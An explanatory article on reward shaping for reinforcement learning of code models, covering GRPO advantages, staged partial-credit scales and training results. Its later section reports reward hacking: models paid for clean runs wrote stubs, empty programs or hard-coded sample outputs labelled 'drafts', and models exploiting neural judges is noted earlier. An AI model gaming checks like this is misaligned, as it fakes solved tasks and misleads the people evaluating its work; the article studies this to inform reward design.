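# Reward shaping for partially correct code

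## How test results train a code model, and how a crash hides sound reasoning

A language model that writes code usually goes through a late stage of training in which it attempts programming problems, a computer runs each attempt against a set of tests, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning, and the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from worked solutions. The score is called the reward, and for code it is most often 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for everything else. A program built on the right idea that crashes because of a small mistake therefore earns the same 0 as nonsense. Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, and researchers have tried many forms of it on code, from credit for running without a crash to credit for sound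 reasoning. Whether any of these can help depends on how a score changes the model.

### From tests to a score

A unit test for a programming problem pairs an input with the output a correct program must give. A program scores 1 on each test it passes and 0 on each test it fails, and its pass rate is the average over all the tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the usual reward, which they call the binary reward, as 1 if the pass rate is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. This reward is also called the outcome-only reward, and a program that earns a 1 is called a full pass.

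The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards alone. For competition programming, a compiler checked the model's answer against a fixed suite of tests. The team did not use trained neural networks to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large-scale training. Each training step used 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 answers. Each sampled answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for the same question form a group. A rollout contained the model's reasoning in prose as well as its final answer, and was initially limited to 32,768 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

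### A program with one wrong lookup

In two-sum, a standard beginner's exercise, a program takes a list of numbers and a target t and must return the positions of the two numbers that add up to t. Suppose one rollout ends in this program.

```python
def two_sum(nums, t):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        j = seen[t - x]
        if j is not None:
            return [j, i]
        seen[x] = i
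```

The function follows the textbook approach. It goes through the list once, keeps a dictionary of the numbers it has seen and their positions, and checks for each new number x whether t − x is already in the dictionary. The error is in the fourth line, which looks up t − x with square brackets. Python raises a KeyError when a key looked up this way is missing, and the dictionary starts empty, so the function crashes on the first number of any non-empty list. Replacing the lookup with `seen.get(t - x)`, which returns None when the key is missing, makes the function correct.

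Now set beside it a stub, a trivial program that runs without error and ignores the problem:

```python
def two_sum(nums, t):
    return [0, 1]
```

Suppose the problem has ten tests, all on non-empty lists, and the right pair happens to be in the first two positions in two of them. The stub passes those two tests, while the dictionary program passes none.

Some crashes leave most test results unaffected. If the model had stored positions in a plain list with t + 1 slots, one for each value from 0 to t, its function would work as long as every number stayed in that range. A negative x makes t − x larger than t, which is past the end of the list, so Python raises an IndexError. If one of the ten tests has a negative number before the pair and the other nine stay within range, this program passes nine tests and crashes on one.

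| Program | Tests passed | Outcome-only reward | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with `seen.get(t - x)` | 10 of 10 | 1 | nothing |
| List of t + 1 slots | 9 of 10 | 0 | a way to handle numbers outside the range |
| Stub | 2 of 10 | 0 | a solution |
| Dictionary with `seen[t - x]` | 0 of 10 | 0 | one changed lookup |

The outcome-only reward gives the last three programs the same reward. Counting passed tests would separate them, but it would rank the program that is one lookup away from correct last, below the stub. A program that crashes only on edge cases still passes other tests, which a reward can count, but one that crashes on every input passes none, so its test record is the same as that of invalid Python. Partial credit (a reward above the minimum for a program that doesn't pass every test) that depends only on tests passed can therefore go to the program that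 fails on negative numbers but not to the one with the KeyError.

Put plainly, such credit can pay the list-of-slots program for its nine passed tests, and it has nothing to give the dictionary program.

### What a group of scores does to the model

A reward of 0 means little by itself. On a problem that the model almost always solves, a 0 is a bad result, while on one that it never solves a 0 is par. Training therefore needs a baseline, and the difference between a rollout's reward and the baseline is the rollout's advantage. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and used for R1, drops the critic and compares the rollouts of a group with one another:

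Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Aᵢ is its advantage. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose first that all 16 rollouts for two-sum fail, including the KeyError program and the stub. In this all-fail group, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and each advantage is exactly 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the group's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model, is therefore the zero vector. The same happens when all 16 pass.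 The problem doesn't show up in the ordinary training charts, since loss and accuracy can look stable while such groups contribute nothing.

If one of the 16 rollouts passes every test, the mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √15/16, about 0.242. The successful rollout gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.0625/0.242, or −0.26. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) in using the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size. Software that divides by 15 instead gives +3.75 and −0.25.

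The KeyError program had no effect on the model in the first group, but now it gets −0.26, the same as the stub. The update harms the model by making the whole answer less likely, including the plan to keep a dictionary of numbers already passed.

The size of the push depends on how the rest of the group did:

| Full passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each full pass | Advantage of each failure |
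|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A near-miss is penalized most on a problem that the model already solves almost every time. Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, lists this division among GRPO's biases, because questions with nearly uniform results have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. Some variants leave the division out. In the group with one full pass, the advantages would then be +0.94 and −0.06, which are smaller but still in a ratio of fifteen to one.

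### When "zero signal" is exact

An outcome-only reward gives no signal at all only when every attempt in a group fails and nothing but the advantage updates the model, though papers on this subject often describe it as giving no signal on hard problems.

Under PPO, which uses a critic, the advantage can be nonzero even when every rollout in a group fails. If the critic predicts 0.1 for a problem and the program earns 0, the advantage is roughly −0.1 regardless of the other rollouts, and the update makes that program less likely. The model can therefore learn from an all-fail group, though it mostly learns to avoid what it just wrote.

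GRPO's objective often also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This penalty is called the KL term, after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Guo and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone screens, shows that only this penalty remains when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. The penalty doesn't favour one rollout over another, so it can't teach the model whether using a dictionary was a good idea. It can still matter, though. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) studied a sparse-reward task with several passes over each batch of rollouts, where every rollout failed in roughly 90% of groups at the start. Once the informative groups had moved the model, the all-fail groups pulled it back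 towards its state when it produced the rollouts, which could be useful.

Extra rewards break the tie in another way. Guo and colleagues added a format reward, weighted equally with the correctness reward, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. If the tags are worth 1 point and fifteen of sixteen wrong programs have them, those fifteen now get +0.26 each and the other gets −3.87. If the KeyError program is among the fifteen, training reinforces it because of its formatting, which has nothing to do with solving two-sum.

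*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) switches to a different loss for all-fail groups. A slowly updated copy of the model, given the correct solution, supplies a target for each token of the failed answer. On a benchmark of science questions, average accuracy rose to 70.31%, from 56.67% with plain GRPO. This is evidence that a model can learn from all-fail groups, though the questions were not programming problems and the method needs a known solution for each. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys other fixes, including resampling until a group has mixed results and computing advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token.

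### How often a group has nothing to compare

If each rollout has an independent chance p of a full pass, the chance that all N rollouts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a group of 16, that is 85% when p is 1%, 18.5% when p is 10%, 2.8% when p is 20% and 0.3% when p is 30%. Groups in which every rollout fails therefore quickly become rare once a model can solve a problem some of the time.

Larger groups help but take more compute. If p is 1% for a problem, a group needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one full pass, and 299 for a 95% chance. If p is zero, no group size is large enough. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) write that with a base model that never succeeds, "performing RL with outcome rewards won't do anything".

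An estimate based on the average success rate over a training set understates the share of all-fail groups. If a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 10%. At a uniform 10% success rate, 18.5% of groups would be all-fail. In this mixed set, the share is the average of 2.8% for the solvable half and 100% for the rest, or about 51%. Real training sets are mixed in this way, so the share of groups without signal has to be measured for each model and set of problems.

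*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. Some of this correlation would appear whatever the mechanism, because a weaker model more often fails every rollout in a group, so the correlation alone cannot establish that the lost training signal lowered performance.

### One number for every token

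An answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the reward is a single number. Working out which of the many choices deserve the praise or the blame is the credit assignment problem, and GRPO in its standard form does not attempt it: every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The program's opening line, the prose that argued for a dictionary and the faulty square brackets all receive −0.26. (Many versions also divide by the answer's length, which changes the amount per token but still treats all tokens of an answer alike.)

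How much harm this does depends on the other rollouts. The advantages in a group add up to zero, with +3.87 for the full pass and −0.26 for each of the fifteen failures. Suppose all sixteen answers had the same length and matched word for word up to the lookup, where one used `seen.get` and the rest used square brackets. The pushes up and down on the shared text would cancel, leaving a net effect only on the choice of lookup. Comparing the answers would therefore assign credit to the right choice without anyone locating the bug.

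If instead the one full pass tried every pair of numbers with two nested loops, and the dictionary programs, including the one with the KeyError, all failed, training would only lower the probability of the dictionary plan. The model would learn to prefer the slower method. Sampled answers rarely match word for word for long, so actual groups fall somewhere between these two cases.

The comparison is also the best argument for leaving the failures' negative advantages alone. Zhang and colleagues consider this same group of one success and fifteen failures, and object to methods that train on the failures separately, because the contrast between the sixteen identifies the behaviour that led to success. On that view, the −0.26 on a sound plan is a downside of a useful measurement. An all-fail group doesn't penalize the sound plan, but it doesn't discourage the faulty lookup either, so the model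 may keep making the same mistake.

### What reward shaping may change, and what it may not

Reward shaping was known to go wrong before language models existed. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a rider can keep gaining points forever by going forward and back. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

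The remedy is to charge for the step back what the step forward paid. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 per step, the cyclist gets +2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back. The round trip costs 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

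In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal with or without this form of shaping. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so which action is best does not change. Klassen points out that it also lowers the value of every policy, good or bad, by that amount, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task.

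To apply this to code, let the state be the problem plus the text written so far, and let each action add a token. An episode runs from the empty page to the finished program. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over an episode of three steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Everything in the middle cancels, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general version for an episode of n steps:

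shaped total = original total + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is harmless, since all rollouts for a problem start from the same place. The term with Φ(sₙ) can cause problems because the final state depends on what the model did. Grześ shows this with an example in which one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping raises their values to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward scores higher for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this, because the last step then cancels the shaping reward the model collected for reaching promising states.

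That condition is restrictive for code, because credit for a finished program that runs, or that passes two tests of ten, amounts to a non-zero Φ(sₙ), which the theorem does not cover. Meeting the condition does not help GRPO either, when it scores each answer by its total reward. With the final potential at zero, shaping shifts all sixteen totals and the group mean by the same −Φ(s₀), so every advantage is unchanged and a group in which every answer fails still provides no signal. Shaping that meets the condition can speed up algorithms that use rewards step by step, but in a method that uses only totals, any extra reward that has an effect also changes the goal.

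As long as partial credit stays below the reward for a full pass, a model that could always write a correct program would still do best by writing one. But a model in training can't always do that, and partial credit can change which of its other options is best. Suppose a model that attempts the dictionary solution gets the lookup right one time in ten and crashes otherwise. Under the outcome-only reward, the attempt earns 0.1 on average and the stub earns 0, so the attempt is the better policy. If passing two of the ten tests earns 0.2, the stub earns 0.2 every time, while the attempt still averages 0.1. The attempt becomes the better policy again only when it succeeds more than one time in five, and at that rate a group of 16 attempts seldom fails entirely anyway. The incentive to write the stub is strongest on the hard problems for which the designer added partial credit, and models in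 later experiments did follow it.

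## Grading a failed program by how far it ran

A staged reward gives a failed program partial credit according to how far it got. The program may not be valid Python, it may start and then crash, it may finish without printing anything, or it may print the wrong answer. The harness, the software that runs a program against its tests, already records how far the program got, so the credit takes almost no extra computation. A staged reward also separates the two-sum program with the KeyError from invalid Python, which a count of passed tests could not do.

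### The four-value scale

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores programs at four levels: +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any test, −0.6 for stopping with a runtime error and −1 for failing to compile, which in Python means a syntax error.

Training used the difference between the sampled program's reward and that of a baseline program, which the model wrote for each problem by taking the most probable token at each step. If the sampled program crashes with a KeyError and the baseline does not compile, the difference is −0.6 − (−1), or +0.4, and the update makes the crashed program more likely. If the baseline is the stub, the difference is −0.3 and the crashed program becomes less likely. A second network, which learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, set each token's weight in the update.

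In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) kept the four reward values for their system PPOCoder, which trains with PPO. They considered the compiler's signal too sparse on its own, so they also rewarded similarity to a reference solution. One term is the fraction of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the syntax tree of the model's program. Another compares how data flows between variables in the two programs.

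For two-sum, these extra terms matter more than the scale. If the reference is the dictionary solution, the KeyError program shares many subtrees with it and the stub shares few, so the crashed program can make up the 0.3 it loses on execution. But every problem then needs a reference solution, and a correct program with two nested loops gets a lower reward than a correct program with a dictionary.

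The four-value scale gives −0.3 both to a program that passes no tests and to one that passes all but one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, added a term that separates them:

−0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / tests run)

The formula's value rises from −0.3 to 1. Their system combined it with the four-value reward and a penalty on the faulty line. A designer can also replace the scale's flat −0.3 with the formula and leave crashes at −0.6. In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) modelled their code reward on the same two projects, but their experiment compared training algorithms, not rewards.

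### Three scales from 2026

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) began by counting each type of program failure. They ran three open models of about 7 billion parameters on APPS+, a collection of competition-style problems in which a program reads text input and prints an answer. Roughly 60% of the failures were wrong outputs, 25% were programs that printed nothing, 8% were timeouts and 5% were crashes. They therefore pictured a near miss more as a program that computes a value but never prints it than as one that crashes on a bad lookup.

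Their functional reward gives 0 for invalid syntax, 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a runtime error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that passes k of T tests gets 0.6 + 0.4k/T. The functional reward makes up 60% of the total, and the other 40% comes from Bandit, a static analyser that checks Python code for risky constructs such as `eval` without running it.

The security term rewards programs that have no findings, and a program that does nothing has none. A stub that passes two tests of ten and has no findings gets 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4, or 0.81. A program that passes every test but has a security score of 0 gets 0.60, so a clean stub can outrank a correct program. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged nothing, so the term added the same 0.4 to every program, including those that were not valid Python.

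*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite slow programs as faster ones. Speed matters only if a program is correct, so a reward for speed alone cannot rank the programs in most groups early in training. *RLPF* therefore gives a failed program −0.05 if the answer contains no code that the harness can extract, 0 if the code does not compile, 0.05 if it compiles but does not run successfully, and 0.10 if it runs but produces wrong output. A correct program gets at least 0.15, and up to 1.26 if it matches the speed of an expert's version.

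*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) uses C++ and gives most early failures a negative reward. The default reward is −1 for prohibited edits or runtime violations, −0.8 for other answers the parser rejects, and −0.5 for a compilation failure or a timeout. A program that avoids all of these earns 0.6 times the fraction of tests it passes, or +1 if it passes them all. The paper does not specify whether an ordinary crash counts as a runtime violation or as a failed test.

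### The crashed program and the stub on each scale

Suppose a wrapper feeds each test to the two-sum function and prints the pair it returns. The KeyError program prints nothing. The stub prints the same pair ten times, and the pair is correct twice. For the C++ scale, suppose the lookup uses `at`, which throws an exception when the key is missing.

| Reward | Does not compile | KeyError program | Stub | Full pass | Break-even rate |
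|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL; PPOCoder without its match terms | −1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 19% |
| The same scale with the pass-rate formula for failed tests | −1 | −0.6 | −0.04 | 1 | 35% |
| SecureCodeRL, functional term | 0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 1 | 60% |
| SecureCodeRL, total with no Bandit findings | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 1 | 60% |
| RLPF | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 1.26 | 50% to 4% |
| *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, default scale | −0.5 | 0 or −1 | 0.12 | 1 | 12% or 56% |

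The last column is for a model that either gets the dictionary solution right or crashes on the lookup. It gives the success rate at which attempting that solution pays exactly as well as always writing the stub:

(stub − crash) / (full pass − crash)

With SecureCodeRL's values the model has to be right three times in five before the honest attempt pays better.

Any scale that scores running above crashing ranks the stub above the program with the right idea, whatever the exact numbers. A correct program has to compile, run and print something, but meeting one more of these conditions does not bring a program closer to a solution in the sense that matters for learning, which is how much the model would have to change. Fixing the KeyError program takes one new lookup, whereas the stub would have to be written from scratch.

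Rewarding stages makes more sense when the model can't meet the conditions they check. In Sijwali and Saha's benchmark, StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python for only 20.2% of the problems, and a model like that has to learn syntax before anything else. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python for 83.4% of the problems and passed every test on 14.3%, so most of its room for improvement is in the later stages.

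A program that crashes on only some tests is also hard to grade. The two-sum variant with a list of t + 1 slots passes nine tests and raises an IndexError on the tenth. If the harness reports a runtime error whenever any test crashes, CodeRL's scale gives this program −0.6, below the stub. SecureCodeRL's formula, applied to its nine passed tests, gives it 0.96. The harness's rule for classifying failures can therefore matter more than the values on the scale.

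### Spacing, gap and sign

Designing a staged reward means deciding how far apart to put the stages, how large a gap to leave below a full pass, and whether to give failures negative values. Under GRPO, these choices matter less than expected in some groups.

The sign of the reward matters least. When a method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward has no effect. A scale from −1 to 1 therefore trains the model identically to a scale from 0 to 1 with the same relative spacing. CodeRL subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which also cancels a constant shift. The sign has a direct effect when a method multiplies the update by the raw reward. In that case, a reward of 0.2 for a crash makes the crashed program more likely, while −0.6 makes it less likely.

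Mishra and colleagues score a compilation failure at −0.5, so a flat 0 for an error in the sandbox itself would reward the model for something its code didn't cause. They instead give the affected sample the average score of the valid samples in its group, which makes its advantage zero once the group's scores are centred.

When a group has only two kinds of outcome, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the spacing between their rewards. In a group of fifteen programs that crash with a KeyError and one stub, SecureCodeRL puts the two kinds 0.48 apart and RLPF only 0.05 apart, but on both scales the stub gets an advantage of +3.87 and each crashed program gets −0.26. A full pass grouped with fifteen equally scored failures would produce the same advantages. The gap below a full pass doesn't reduce the stub's advantage, because no program in this group passes. Without the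 division, the stub would get +0.45 on SecureCodeRL's functional scale and +0.05 on RLPF's, so smaller gaps between stages would produce smaller updates.

Once a group also contains a full pass, the gap has a real effect. The next table shows the advantages in a group of 16 with one full pass, five stubs and ten KeyError programs.

| Reward | Full pass | Each stub | Each KeyError program |
|---|---|---|---|
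| Outcome-only | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| CodeRL's scale | +3.62 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| SecureCodeRL, functional term | +2.24 | +1.04 | −0.75 |
| RLPF, correct program no faster than the original | +2.56 | +0.92 | −0.72 |
| RLPF, correct program as fast as the expert's | +3.86 | −0.14 | −0.31 |

The table shows how the reward values from CodeRL and SecureCodeRL would work in GRPO, which neither used. Under SecureCodeRL's values, training reinforces the stubs even though the group includes a correct program. RLPF's values do the same when the correct program is slow, because its reward of 0.15 is only 0.05 above the reward for wrong output. When the correct program is fast, its reward raises the mean above the stubs' reward. RLPF guarantees that every correct program outranks every failed one, but the update can still reinforce failures. Preventing that requires a much higher reward for a full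 pass than for the best failure.

The same table shows that the KeyError program, whose plan is sound, gets a lower advantage on every staged scale than under the outcome-only reward. The only exception is when the rest of its group is worse, for example when most answers don't compile.

### What the training runs found

Liu and colleagues made the earliest measurement, training the 770-million-parameter model CodeT5 and testing it on the 5,000 test problems of APPS. With supervised training alone, 1.30% of its first attempts were full passes. Adding the four-value reward raised this to 1.37%, equivalent to three or four more problems. Adding the line-level penalty and the pass-rate term as well raised it to 1.45%. The four-value reward's 0.07-point gain is over supervised training alone, so it doesn't show whether rewarding only full passes would have done as well.

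Liu and colleagues also compared program outcomes using a larger model, CodeGen 2.7B, and about 20 programs per problem. After training with the full system, fewer programs ended in an error, more passed, and more ran but failed a test. They attribute the increase in failed tests to repaired programs that now run but give wrong answers. They conclude that their method handles compiler and runtime errors better than semantic errors. One would expect this pattern from a reward for getting further, though the line-level penalty may have caused part of it.

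SecureCodeRL's results come from 20 prompts per model. Sijwali and Saha started from DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and compared a supervised baseline with three versions trained with PPO.

| Version | Valid syntax | At least one test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-simple | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-fresh | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0 of 20 |
| PPO-continue, resumed from PPO-simple with partial credit | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

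The headline gain, from 45% to 60%, is a difference of three prompts out of 20. If the two models were equally good and their outputs independent, a difference of at least three prompts in either direction would occur about half the time. The 5% is one prompt. A model that truly passes a test on 5% of prompts would score zero out of 20 more than a third of the time, so the baseline, which scored zero, could have the same ability.

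The increase from 3 valid programs to 12 is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts. But PPO-continue also had more training than PPO-simple, and two of the three PPO versions ended up below the supervised baseline. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and list a comparison of binary and partial-credit rewards as future work.

Their reported mean rewards are also puzzling. Every baseline program has a security score of 1 and 45% have valid syntax, so the baseline's mean total reward should be at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45, or about 0.45. They report 0.40, which is what they would get if the functional term counted only passed tests.

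Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, a short paper at the embedded-systems conference LCTES, tested the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 prompts. Training with the binary reward first and then partial credit reached 63% valid syntax, compared with 27% for partial credit from the start. The model trained with the switch passed at least one test on a single attempt for 9% of prompts. PPO with only the binary reward fell below the supervised baseline.

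With a hundred prompts, the gap between 63% and 27% is convincing evidence that the two trained models differ. Both had partial credit, however, so the gap is evidence about the schedule rather than about whether partial credit helps. The schedule that worked began with the binary reward, which should waste time if, as is usually argued, a weak model can learn nothing from it. The total amount of training may have mattered more than the order.

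The 9% has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 16%, and it is not a full-pass rate, since the two-sum stub would count as a success. Pilots of this size can show that the training code works and that a reward changes what a model writes, in particular whether it writes valid Python. Neither pilot reports a full-pass rate for its trained models, so they don't show whether the models solve more problems.

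Mishra and colleagues report how many of 26 C++ tasks were fully solved, with four trials each. The base model, GLM-4.7-Flash, solved 0.5 tasks on average in the first round of testing, and supervised training on prepared examples raised this to 9.5. The average reached 11.25 (95% interval 7.5 to 15) after further training on other tasks and then reinforcement learning on a phone-number exercise. The phone-number run replaced the staged scale with the average of twelve checks, each worth +1 or −1. The best result, 11.75, comes from four selected trials. Six of the 26 tasks were also in the training set. These results do not test the staged scale, because the prompts changed between configurations and no run isolates the effect of the reward.

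Of the 2026 studies, only RLPF has an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages, with 8 programs per group, and tested it on 306 tasks from other task families.

| Reward used in training | Correct programs out of 306 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34 (11.1%) |
| Full RLPF reward | 167 (54.6%) |
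| Without the stages for failed programs | 121 (39.5%) |
| Without the bonus for beating the original's speed | 124 (40.5%) |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert's speed | 122 (39.9%) |
| Binary reward for correctness | 153 (50.0%) |

Removing the failure stages lowers the result by 15 percentage points (third row), but removing either speed bonus lowers it about as much, and those bonuses go only to programs that are already correct. The binary reward, which has neither stages nor bonuses, still reaches 50.0%. Jing and colleagues trained each variant once, with the same random seed, and write that the results "cannot establish component necessity".

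The model trained with the full reward solved 14 more tasks than the one trained with the binary reward. It solved 34 that the binary-reward model missed, and missed 20 that the binary-reward model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, before allowing for variation between training runs. The full reward had a much clearer advantage in speed, with 46.4% of all tasks solved faster than the original program, against 31.7% for the binary reward. Because the full reward directly rewards speed, that alone could explain this advantage, without any effect from the failure stages.

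The breakdown of failures is even less favourable to the full reward. Its stages give a model credit for compiling and running, so one would expect fewer failures of that kind. But in the only count that covers both models, the model trained with the full reward failed to compile or run on 90 tasks, compared with 60 for the model trained with the binary reward. These categories need some caution, because a separate count in the same paper lists 131 compilation failures under the full reward. That separate count includes few crashes, with 6 run failures before training and 8 after, so it is a poor test of giving credit to programs that crash, like the one with the KeyError.

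## Credit for not crashing, and how models collected it without solving anything

The simplest staged reward has one stage below a full pass, which gives a small fixed credit to any program that finishes without an error, even if all its output is wrong. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Agnostics* while teaching Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write Lua. Lua makes up about half a per cent of the largest public collection of code, so a model may struggle to write Lua that runs at all. One would therefore expect credit for running to help.

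Training used GRPO on 5,369 problems from the competition site Codeforces, with 32 rollouts per group. Each problem requires a program that reads input and prints an answer. The main run used the outcome-only reward. In two extra runs, a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output on a test earned a reward of 0.2.

On this scale the two-sum stub earns 0.2 and the program with the KeyError earns 0. The list-of-slots program also earns 0 if a crash on any test counts as an error. (This is for Python. In Lua the faulty lookup would do no harm, because Lua returns nil for a missing key.)

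| Training reward for Lua | Full passes, Codeforces test problems | Full passes, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| With 0.2 for a clean run, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| With 0.2 for a clean run, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

Of the 105 Codeforces problems in the test set, the model trained without the credit solved the equivalent of 26, compared with 14 and about 16 for the two models trained with it.

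The gap on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 499 competition problems, is less certain. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues list two more outcome-only runs with the same group size and sampling temperature, which scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The 23.00% is the best of these three runs, and chance can move the score by three points. One of the two partial-credit runs beat the weakest outcome-only run. If the credit made no difference, two runs picked at random from these five would rank this low about one time in five. The credit may still have done harm, since the other partial-credit run scored 18.57%, lower than any of the sixteen runs in the team's comparison of training settings.

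The paper gives no repeat runs for the Codeforces test problems, so the normal spread of scores between runs is unknown there. It would have to be about three times as wide as on LiveCodeBench for chance to explain the gap. The credit slowed learning but did not stop it, since both partial-credit models remained well ahead of the untrained model, which solved 11% of LiveCodeBench in Lua.

In the training records, the average reward from clean runs rose faster than that from full passes. In the answers the team read, the model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". Some models wrote empty programs, which also run without an error.

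The team also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, which are the sample inputs and outputs in the problem statement. Models hard-coded the samples and again called the result a draft. If the two-sum statement gives the list 2, 7, 11, 15 with the target 9 and the answer "0 1", a program that always prints "0 1" passes the public test. The team reported no scores for this version and dropped partial credit altogether.

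### When a stub earns more than an honest attempt

Let c be the credit for a clean run, p the chance that an honest attempt is a full pass, and q the chance that a failed attempt runs cleanly and so earns the credit anyway. An honest attempt then earns p + (1 − p)qc on average. A stub earns c every time. The stub earns more when

c > p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

With p at 5% and q at 50%, the threshold is 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. A credit of 0.2 is twice that. Other values give these thresholds:

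| Chance of a full pass (p) | No failed attempt runs cleanly (q = 0) | Half do (q = 50%) | Nine in ten do (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The break-even rates for the staged scales apply when every failed attempt crashes, which is the q = 0 column. Thresholds rise towards the right because honest failures also receive the credit, so a model gains less by giving up. The credit is therefore safest for a model whose failures nearly all run cleanly, but such a model has little to learn from it.

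With a credit of 0.2 and a q of 50%, the stub has a higher expected reward than a real attempt on every problem the model solves less than 11% of the time. In Fortran, another of the five languages in *Agnostics*, Qwen3-4B solved only 0.09% of the training problems before training, so any credit above about 0.002 would give the stub the higher expected reward. Training with the outcome-only reward still raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench in Fortran from near zero to 15%.

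The threshold compares two ways of answering at one moment, but p changes during training. The Lua models lost between a third and a half of their full passes. They would probably have lost few if they had written stubs only on problems below the 11% line, because they would rarely have solved those problems anyway. One explanation is that they started writing stubs early, when p was still low on problems they could have learned to solve. Once a model stops attempting a problem, it gets no successes to learn from, and p stays low. The published figures do not break the loss down by problem, so this is a guess.

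### Why a smaller credit can pull just as hard

Under GRPO, cutting the credit from 0.2 to 0.02 helps less than one would expect, even though 0.02 is well below the threshold of 0.095.

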